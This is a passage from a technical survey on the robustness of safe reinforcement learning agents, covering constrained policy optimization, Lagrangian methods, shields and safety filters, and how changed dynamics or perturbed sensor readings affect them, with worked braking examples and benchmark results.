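# Robustness of safe reinforcement learning agents to changed dynamics and perturbed observations

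## Safe reinforcement learning and the two ways testing can differ from training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured harm, such as collisions or dangerous blood sugar levels, under a limit. Most agents learn in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described training "mostly or entirely in simulation" as typical. The agent then has to control a robot, a car or an insulin pump in conditions that differ somewhat from the simulation. The environment may respond differently to the agent's actions, or the agent's sensors may give wrong readings of the environment's state. Either of these separate problems can make a safe agent unsafe.

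### Rewards, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, for example the position and speed of a car, and the agent takes an action $a_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, or dynamics, gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$.

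A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$, which the agent receives for unsafe events, and a cost limit $d$. In the formulation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. In the simulated tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar or knocks a fragile vase. For running robots, the cost is their speed. A constrained policy is a single policy that learns to earn reward under such a limit, with no separate safety component. It is the usual baseline in this field, and Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as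 the standard formalism for safe exploration.

Reward and safety usually conflict, so some unsafe policy collects more reward than the best safe one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, call such problems tempting. They proved, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. An agent that learns this policy in training will therefore exceed the limit if any change at test time raises its expected cost.

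### How the baseline algorithms enforce the limit

The simplest family turns the limit into a price. A Lagrangian method trains the policy on the reward minus a multiple of the cost, $r - \lambda c$, and adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and unsafe actions become less attractive. Once the cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and the policy can go after more reward.

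Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), change $\lambda$ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly adapted to one value of $\lambda$ before it changes. They proved that training converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the limit. Their experiments also show why a fixed penalty weight is a poor substitute. They limited average motor torque to 25% on six simulated robots. A fixed weight of 100 cut torque to 2.4% on the Swimmer robot, which then hardly moved, but left the Humanoid at 30.5%. With RCPO, final torque was between 15.2% and 26.7% on all six. On the Walker robot, however, a fixed weight of 0.1 gave both less torque and more reward than RCPO.

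PPO-Lagrangian applies the same idea to Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues credit Ray and colleagues with the first implementation. The agent can break the limit while the weight is still adapting, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter. The rule also doesn't aim to keep costs below the limit by a margin. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes the rule in RCPO as keeping cumulative costs close to their thresholds, which is also where Liu and colleagues' result places the optimum.

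Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, puts the limit inside each update instead. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

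The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy there, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. That prediction holds only for similar policies, so the second condition keeps the new policy inside a "trust region", a small distance $\delta$ from the old one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution obeys

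$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. This is a real guarantee but a weak one. At the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, the denominator alone multiplies the permitted overshoot by 10,000.

Practical versions of CPO are looser still, because they solve a simplified copy of the problem. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), list sampling error, Taylor approximation and the approximate inversion of a very large matrix as sources of error, and note that CPO needs extra steps to recover from the violations that follow. Three later algorithms rearrange the update:

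- PCPO first takes a step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the predicted limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward over four tasks.
- FOCOPS first works out the ideal update without asking whether the neural network can represent it, then fits the network to that ideal. Its formula multiplies the old probability of each action by $\exp\big((A - \nu A_C)/\lambda\big)$, up to normalization, so costly actions lose probability as $\nu$ grows. The $\lambda$ here is a fixed temperature, and $\nu$ does the work of the penalty weight.
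- CUP keeps PCPO's order, reward step and then projection, but uses ordinary gradient descent and so avoids the matrix inversion. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, introduced it.

FOCOPS and CUP both raise $\nu$ when cost exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. Lagrangian methods use the same rule, so the families overlap.

Agents often exceed the cost limit even in the training environment. The CUP experiments compared six algorithms on simulated robots and averaged the cost over the last 500 training iterations. In the table, TRPO-Lagrangian is the penalty method applied to Trust Region Policy Optimization, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends.

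| Task (cost limit) | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 120.76 | 131.07 | 112.45 | 174.80 | 101.31 | 99.11 |
| Hopper (83) | 76.60 | 40.36 | 83.28 | 36.63 | 102.30 | 79.98 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 42.07 | 49.58 | 54.91 | 74.39 | 26.54 | 23.31 |
| Humanoid (20) | 26.13 | 18.22 | 22.94 | 48.66 | 20.04 | 19.91 |
| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 43.64 | 53.77 | 41.17 | 50.80 | 47.73 | 48.23 |

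The five older algorithms finished above the cost limit in 17 of 25 cases, a few of them only slightly. CUP's designers ran the comparison, which may have biased the results in CUP's favor, but baselines exceed their limits under the original conditions often enough that a high cost under changed conditions proves little unless the original cost is also reported.

Sauté RL takes another route and changes the environment rather than the algorithm. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $z_0 = d$ and shrinks with each cost:

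$$z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma .$$

Once the budget is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal task objective. This lets the policy act more carefully as the budget runs down, and any standard algorithm can train it. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one. Implementations use a finite penalty, so they only approximate this guarantee.

The other methods limit average cost. If the limit is 25 per episode, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth satisfies it. The expected cost also depends on the environment's transition function, which the usual notation $J_C(\pi)$ omits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) writes that function into each value and expectation in CPO, making explicit that the constraint applies only to cost under those dynamics. Lagrangian methods use the penalty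 weight only during training, so a frozen policy has no mechanism for penalizing cost more heavily if costs double on a real robot. Sauté keeps counting real costs against its budget, but its policy learned in the simulator how much budget each action tends to use.

The main alternative is to add a second component that acts during deployment. In some designs, a task policy is trained to maximize reward, and a shield blocks or replaces any proposed action it classifies as unsafe. In others, a separate safety policy takes over when danger is near. In *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe algorithms, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) call designs with a separate safety layer "hierarchical" and methods such as CPO, which solve the whole constrained problem at once, "end-to-end". One of their hierarchical examples replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe.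 A second component can catch mistakes that the task policy never learned to avoid, but it also needs some knowledge of the dynamics and some observation of the state.

### Changed dynamics and perturbed observations

Write $P^0$ for the transition function in training. Under a dynamics shift, the environment follows a different function $P$ at test time, and the policy still receives the true state:

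$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P \neq P^0 .$$

Lower friction, a heavier load and a patient with different insulin sensitivity are all dynamics shifts. Under an observation perturbation, the dynamics stay as they were and the policy's input changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state before the policy receives it:

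$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P^0(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The true state $s_t$ still drives the transition. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ bounds the error. Liu and colleagues require $\|\nu(s) - s\|_p \le \varepsilon$, which keeps the false state in a small ball around the true one. Covering a delayed sensor requires a slightly wider definition, because the policy then receives an earlier state and the error depends on the past. Disturbed actions count as changed dynamics here because, if a motor delivers less force than the policy commands, the same command leads to different next states.

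Zhang and colleagues illustrate their setting with a car that relies on GPS and drives into a wall. Changed dynamics or a perturbed observation can each cause such a crash on its own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the policy has learned to brake 10 metres before a wall, on a road where the car needs 8 metres to stop. On a wet road the car needs 12 metres, so it hits the wall even though the GPS is exact and it brakes at 10 metres. If the road is dry but the GPS places the car 3 metres further from the wall than it is, the car brakes 7 metres from the wall and also hits it.

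The first car's readings show the problem, because the car slows less than it should for the same braking. The second car's readings look normal, because a constant offset in position doesn't affect the measured changes in position. Software that re-estimates friction could help the first car but not the second. Braking earlier would help both, but how much earlier depends on the road for the first car and on the sensor error for the second.

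Perturbed observations and changed dynamics also have different theoretical models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed observation perturbation $\nu$ merges with the policy into a single policy, so the agent behaves like an ordinary agent with a worse policy in an unchanged world. They proved that if $\nu$ is instead the most damaging perturbation for whatever policy the agent adopts, there may be no policy that depends only on the current observation and is best in every state, and randomized policies can beat all deterministic ones. In their three-state example, the normally optimal policy earns nothing once an adversary misreports the states, while choosing actions at random still earns some reward. A robust Markov decision process models changed physical parameters. In this model, the environment picks the worst transition function from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the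 agent observes the true state.

### Random or worst-case, fixed or changing

Both kinds of change come in random and worst-case forms. Random noise follows a distribution that ignores the policy, such as a Gaussian error on each sensor reading. A worst-case change is the most harmful one within a set, which for safety means the one with the highest cost:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_C^{P}(\pi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\nu:\ \|\nu(s)-s\|_p \le \varepsilon} J_C(\pi \circ \nu),$$

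where $J_C^P$ is the expected cost under dynamics $P$ and $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on perturbed observations. The gap between the two forms can be large. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark that puts disturbed observations, actions and environments into one interaction loop, had a language model choose the false readings for a simulated four-legged robot under a PPO policy. Its choices cut reward more than uniform noise of the same range. A policy that withstands random noise has therefore not shown that it withstands a chosen error of equal size. The converse caution applies too, because a faulty sensor rarely picks the worst possible reading at every step.

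The effect of noise also depends on whether the agent encountered it in training. Gu and colleagues tested standard algorithms on a simulated running robot, adding Gaussian noise to its observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the noise appeared only at test time.

The remaining distinction is when the shift happens. In many tests it stays fixed for a whole episode. For example, a robot's torso is 0.5 units long instead of 0.3, or the floor is slippery from start to finish. The transition function is new but constant, so an agent that can adapt can estimate it from the early steps. In other tests the shift happens during the episode, such as when wind picks up or a person pushes the robot, and the transition function becomes a sequence $P_t$. Gu and colleagues support both kinds of test, with disturbances at every step, once per episode or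 at intervals. A method that estimates friction in the first few seconds can do well on a road that is wet throughout, but its estimate can be wrong when it reaches a patch of ice.

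## How shields and safety policies override an agent, and what they rely on

At each time step, a shield or safety policy receives the observed state $\hat s_t$ and the task policy's proposed action $a_t^{\text{task}}$, and the agent executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } (\hat s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \text{ passes a safety check,} \\ a_t^{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

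Shields, which control engineers call safety filters, differ in how they check an action and where they get the replacement $a_t^{\text{safe}}$. Every check uses a model or past data to predict what will follow from an action, starting from the current observation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes shielding as a runtime method that "ensures provable safety". Such proofs assume that the model and the observation are right.

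### Computing a shield in advance from a known model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the whole shield before the agent starts. The designer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "an opened valve stays open for three seconds". The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do.

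Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An algorithm combines these rules with the abstraction into a game of 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, and then the controller picks an action. Solving the game gives the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the controller can keep the tank safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in $W$.

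For the tank, this rule forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve lets in up to 6 litres before it is allowed to close again, and there might be no outflow in that time, so 94 litres could become 100.

This shield could fail if its assumptions about the inflow or the water level are wrong. If the water pressure rises and 3 litres flow in each second, the shield still permits opening the valve at level 93, and up to 9 litres enter a tank with room for 7. If the inflow is normal but the gauge reads 5 litres too low, the tank holds 98 litres at a reading of 93, and up to 6 more enter when there is room for only 2. Alshiekh and colleagues prove safety only for environments that conform to the abstraction. Their construction counts the game as won once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, and from then on the shield permits every action.

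A shield of this kind can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement works even with a frozen policy. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid actions that the shield always intercepts.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. The only input to the car's shield was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. None of these tests used a shield with a wrong model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the method's main downside, and argue it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state.

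The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the model easier to obtain by generating it automatically from a grid-world simulator. It then computes the risk of every action in every state. Any errors in the simulator's dynamics carry over to the shield. Estimating the model from data is also risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields built on single best estimates of the transition probabilities violated safety, and proposes shields that allow for a set of possible dynamics instead.

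### Simulating the safety policy before accepting an action

Computing a shield in advance can require a check of every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state that the agent is about to enter. The method needs a dynamics function $f$, which Bastani assumes to be known and deterministic, a set of safe states and a safety policy. It also needs a set of invariant states, in which the safety policy can keep the robot safe forever. A walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering in place is in such a state. At each step the shield does the following:

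1. It computes the next state under the task policy's action, $x' = f(x, \pi_{\text{task}}(x))$.
2. Starting from $x'$, it simulates the safety policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches an invariant state without leaving the safe states, the shield executes the task policy's action. Otherwise it executes the safety policy's action.

The safety proof works by induction. The robot starts in an invariant state. At each later step, either the shield has just confirmed that the safety policy can rescue the robot from the next state, or the safety policy is continuing a rescue that the shield confirmed earlier.

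For a car, the safety policy may just brake. When the safe action is less obvious, Bastani trains a policy to bring the robot to rest, and a conventional feedback controller then holds it there. A badly trained safety policy reduces reward but does not make the robot less safe, because its failures show up in simulation before the robot depends on it.

This protection requires an accurate simulation. If the floor is more slippery than $f$ implies, the real robot keeps sliding after the simulated one has stopped safely. A few steps later, the safety policy may fail even in simulation, but the algorithm can still only execute that policy. Bastani also assumes accurate perception, so that the simulation starts from the true state.

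The experiment used cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right at a set speed while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians of upright. The policies trained on episodes of 200 steps. In tests of the same length, the pole stayed within its limit in 100% of the states visited, with or without the shield, and the unshielded policy travelled further. When Bastani lengthened the episodes to 1,000 steps, the shielded policy still kept the pole within its limit in 100% of states, but the unshielded policy did so in almost none.

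The physics stayed the same in the longer episodes, which Bastani presents as a change in the environment, so the function $f$ and the shield's simulations were as accurate as in the short ones. The result is good evidence that a shield can contain a task policy that fails outside its training conditions, but it doesn't show whether the shield would work under a dynamics shift, which would have made its own predictions wrong.

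Several related methods also keep a safety policy in reserve. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews model predictive shielding and two of these methods, Backup CBF and gatekeeper, and compares the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive.

### Handing over when a learned risk estimate is too high

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, do without a supplied model. Their agent learns from examples of accidents when to hand control to a safety policy, which they call the recovery policy. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

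$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 elsewhere, and the episode ends at the first violation. The switching rule is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}, \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) > \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}. \end{cases}$$

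The threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is a tolerated level of risk and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

The designers first cause safety violations on purpose to collect training data. In the navigation tasks, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a robot that had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they added noise to the controls near the blocks and collected 20,000 transitions, of which 363 contained violations. The critic and the recovery policy learn from these data first. The task policy then starts training with the switching rule active, and all three keep learning from new experience. When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy still trains on the action it proposed, so that it can learn what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

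Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for reward and safety together. In six simulated tasks, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was 3 times as high. These results support using separate policies for reward and safety, but they don't measure robustness, because the violations were counted during training in an environment that didn't change.

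The critic replaces a dynamics model with a summary of past transitions. If friction or load changes, the summary describes the old environment until enough new experience corrects it, and a frozen critic is never corrected. The discount also limits how early the critic can trigger a handover. Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.55$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} = 0.05$ on the surgical robot. A collision certain to happen in $n$ steps contributes $0.55^n$ to the estimate, which is 0.0503 for $n = 5$ and 0.028 for $n = 6$. Even a perfect critic therefore hands over no more than five steps before a certain collision, which would be too late if changed dynamics meant the robot needed eight steps to stop.

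The same experiments show where the method failed. In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active in 95% to 98% of violations, depending on the version. The critic's estimate had crossed the threshold in these cases, but either it crossed too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations, so the critic's estimate must have stayed below the threshold for the actions that led to them. A better recovery policy would not have helped there, because the switching rule never activated it.

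### Learned critics with a fallback policy

A safety critic has to distinguish states that are close to danger but recoverable from states where failure is unavoidable. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car one metre from the curb at 80 km/h, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision. They train a value function that is positive where the system can stay safe and negative in irrecoverable states. The shield accepts the agent's action if its value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The right threshold is 0 if the value function is learned perfectly, but the designer can raise it to make the shield intervene earlier when the function is imperfect.

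Sue and colleagues needed a large margin when they moved from simulation to hardware. They trained a safety policy to keep a soft silicone limb within 30° of vertical. Their simulator, fitted to measurements of the limb, had a typical error of about 15°, half the permitted range. On the real limb, they had to use a threshold of 90 instead of 0. The limb then stayed within its limit, but they describe the resulting filter as very conservative. The test used a single fixed sequence of movements, so it shows that a margin can cover a real dynamics shift, but not how reliably.

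*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of learned fallback policy in two shields. The value-based shield switches to the fallback policy if the learned safety value of the current situation is too low. The rollout-based shield follows the logic of model predictive shielding with a learned safety policy. It simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated robot safely comes to rest.

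The tests used a small wheeled robot in two Safety Gymnasium tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and driving along a circle between walls. In five training runs per task, the rollout-based shield allowed no violations. The value-based shield allowed some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to approximation error in the neural network. Both shields did better than CPO and than an unconstrained algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation.

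The zero covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps, after the fallback policy had already trained for 2 million. The experiment also ran in a simulator, where a rollout can reproduce the environment's dynamics and so corrects mistakes in the learned value. On a robot whose dynamics differ from the simulation, the rollout would have errors too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rollout or the learned value would then be the better check.

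Oh and colleagues also proved that a shield need not cost reward. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without failing. A perfect shield changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of $\Omega^*$. If the agent starts in $\Omega^*$, then

$$V^*_{\text{shielded}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) \quad \text{for all } s \in \Omega^*,$$

where the left side is the best return achievable behind the shield and the right side is the best return of any policy that never fails. Training behind the shield can therefore lead to the best safe policy, even though the task policy learns nothing about safety itself. The proof requires dynamics that stay fixed. When friction falls, $\Omega^*$ shrinks, because some states from which the car could once stop now lead to a collision. A shield that was perfect on the dry road then permits actions that leave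 the new, smaller set.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply this result to robots with many joints. In a Lagrangian method, reward and penalty train the same network and can push it in opposite directions. FAITH gives safety its own networks:

- A safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the lowest peak harm that is still achievable after action $a$. Positive values mean that a violation is unavoidable.
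- A backup actor learns the least harmful action in each state, which the critic needs for its own training.
- A filter network receives the state and the proposed action and adds a correction.

The filter's training minimizes

$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big),$$

where $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the corrected action and $\delta$ a safety margin. The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalizes actions whose predicted harm comes too close to a violation or passes it. The task policy trains on reward alone, but its actions pass through the filter, so it learns what the filter will do to them. This matters for performance. On a driving task, return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the task policy no longer trained through the filter. A new task policy that trained behind a finished, frozen filter reached 18.5, with no violations.

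A simulated humanoid had to keep every part of its body out of a protected area while walking. It did so in 80.4% of walks without a filter and 99.95% with FAITH, which kept 97% of the return. When the robot was pushed at the start of each episode, 21.5% of episodes were safe without a filter and 85.5% with FAITH. A simpler filter, based on a hand-built model of the robot's motion, was safe in 84.5% of episodes and earned more reward than FAITH.

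Some pushes left the robot with no safe action. An accept-or-replace rule offers no way to choose an action in that case, but FAITH's loss still favors the one with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. The pushes were part of the task, so this did not test the robot on an unseen shift.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee. They ran it on a physical humanoid, but reported no safety statistics and didn't measure the effect of sensor noise or delay. The robot's laser scanner delivered 10 scans per second and the controller ran at 50 steps per second, so the controller used each scan for five steps.

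### Model, data and observation in each design

| Design | From a dynamics model | From past data | From the current observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | A finite model of everything the environment can do | Nothing, unless the designer estimated the model from data | The level, position or other fact that locates the system in the model |
| Model predictive shielding (Bastani) | A simulation that is right for up to $N$ steps | The safety policy, if it is a learned one | The starting state of the simulation |
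| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | Nothing supplied; one version learns a model for planning | The critic and the recovery policy | The input to the critic and to both policies |
| Value-based shield (Sue and colleagues, Oh and colleagues) | A simulator for training only | The value function and the fallback policy | The input to both |
| Rollout-based shield (Oh and colleagues) | A simulation that is right for up to 100 steps | The fallback policy | The starting state of the simulation |
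| FAITH (Zhang, Singh and colleagues) | A simulator for training only | The critic and the filter | The input to the filter and the task policy |

A learned critic has no explicit model, but it still depends on the dynamics because its estimates hold for the friction and mass in its training data. An engineer who notices a shift can change the friction value in an explicit model and recompute the shield, and some later shields estimate or bound such values themselves. A critic represents friction only implicitly in its network weights, so it needs new data after a shift. Designers can prepare it by varying the simulator or by training the safety policy against an adversary, but they have to do so before the shift.

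### A braking car with a wrong friction value, a wrong sensor or both

A car with the simplest safety policy, full braking, shows how the two kinds of error combine. The car drives at $v = 10$ m/s. Its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tires and road and $g = 9.81$ m/s². The shield's model assumes $\mu = 0.8$, which gives 6.4 m. The shield lets the task policy drive on until the sensor shows an obstacle 7 m away, and then it brakes. If the true distance $x$ at that moment is too short, the car hits the obstacle at

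$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2 \mu g x}.$$

| Friction | Sensor | True distance when braking starts | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Correct | 7 m | 6.4 m | Stops 0.6 m before the obstacle |
| 0.4 | Correct | 7 m | 12.7 m | Hits at 6.7 m/s |
| 0.8 | Reads 1 m too far | 6 m | 6.4 m | Hits at 2.4 m/s |
| 0.4 | Reads 1 m too far | 6 m | 12.7 m | Hits at 7.3 m/s |

The spare 0.6 m is enough if friction drops to about 0.73 or the sensor reads 0.6 m too far, but not if both happen at once. The effects of larger errors don't simply add up, so testing one fault at a time doesn't predict the result of both. The sensor error turns a safe stop into a 2.4 m/s collision on the dry road, but it raises the impact speed by only 0.6 m/s on the wet road, because weak braking removes less speed per metre.

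To cover both faults, the shield has to plan for the lowest friction and the largest sensor error together:

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \mu_{\min}\, g} + e_{\max} = 12.7 + 1 = 13.7 \text{ m}.$$

This nearly doubles the braking distance. On a dry day with a working sensor, the car stops unnecessarily early, 7.4 m before the obstacle instead of 0.6 m. The shield also interrupts the task policy whenever something comes within 13.7 m, even if the car would have turned off or the obstacle would have moved away. In traffic, where other cars are often that close, the shield would have to hold the speed down all the time. At a reading of 7 m, the original rule permits about 10.5 m/s and the cautious one about 6.9 m/s. The high threshold on the soft limb had the same kind of drawback.

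### Why a shared sensor is not an independent check

With the faulty sensor, adding a shield to a task policy that already brakes at 7 m changes nothing. Both receive a reading of 7 m when the obstacle is 6 m away. The shield calculates correctly from that reading and would override a task policy that ignored it, but it can't detect that the reading is wrong.

A shield prevents fewer crashes if it tends to fail at the same time as the task policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the task policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 of every 100 encounters with an obstacle, and that the shield is unable to catch a dangerous action in 1 of every 100 encounters. If the two failures are unrelated, 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash. If both happen only when fog corrupts the range sensor, the crash rate is 1 in 100, the same as without a shield. Testing in clear weather could not distinguish these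 two cases.

These designs often give the agent and its safety mechanism the same observations. Sue and colleagues feed the same observations to the task policy and the safety policy, and in Thananjeyan and colleagues' surgical experiment one overhead camera supplied all the observations. In the Seaquest test of Alshiekh and colleagues, however, the agent received only screen images, while the shield's inputs came from the internal state of the game simulator. Corrupting the images would therefore have misled the agent without affecting the shield. A physical robot cannot read the state of the world directly, so a comparable separation needs a second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar beside a camera. Alternatively, the shield can allow for errors in its own input with a margin, like the extra metre in the braking example.

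Training in the same simulator similarly links the dynamics errors of two components. If a task policy and a safety policy both learn to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, they will both brake too late on a wet road, even if they share no network weights and have separate sensors.

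## How robustness is measured and compared

A robustness test runs a trained agent under changed conditions and summarizes thousands of time steps in a few numbers. The choice of numbers can change which agent looks safer.

### Return and cost

Suppose a test runs $N$ episodes and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps. Its return and episode cost are

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{i,t}, \qquad C_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t},$$

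and the simplest report gives the average of each. These sums usually omit the discount factor, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

Return alone does not measure safety. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, tested a simulated robot arm on opening a drawer under 14 conditions outside its training range. Two methods succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. One was SPiDR, which in training penalizes actions whose safety is uncertain. It kept the joint-limit cost within budget in 84% of episodes. The other was domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulator settings. It had no cost limit in training and stayed within budget in 0% of episodes.

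Cost alone is just as misleading, because an agent that does nothing rarely hits anything. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents under a cost limit of 25 to drive a simulated racing car past eight concrete barricades. One Lagrangian baseline finished within the limit, with an average cost of 22.8, but its return was 0.2. Their method had a cost of 22.5 and a return of 31.8.

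Even when return and cost are both reported, returns can be compared only if they are computed from the same reward. One method adds a bonus to the training reward, based on how safe the camera image looks to a vision-language model. The bonus can reach 0.1 per step, or 100 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a return that includes it can't be compared with one that doesn't. Sootla and colleagues, whose method also changes the training objective, avoid this problem by scoring every agent on the original task objective. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) plots return against cost for unfamiliar dynamics, with the best methods in the corner of high return and low cost.

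Episode cost has another weakness when episodes can end early. A drone that crashes after 50 steps has no time to collect more cost. The cost rate corrects for this:

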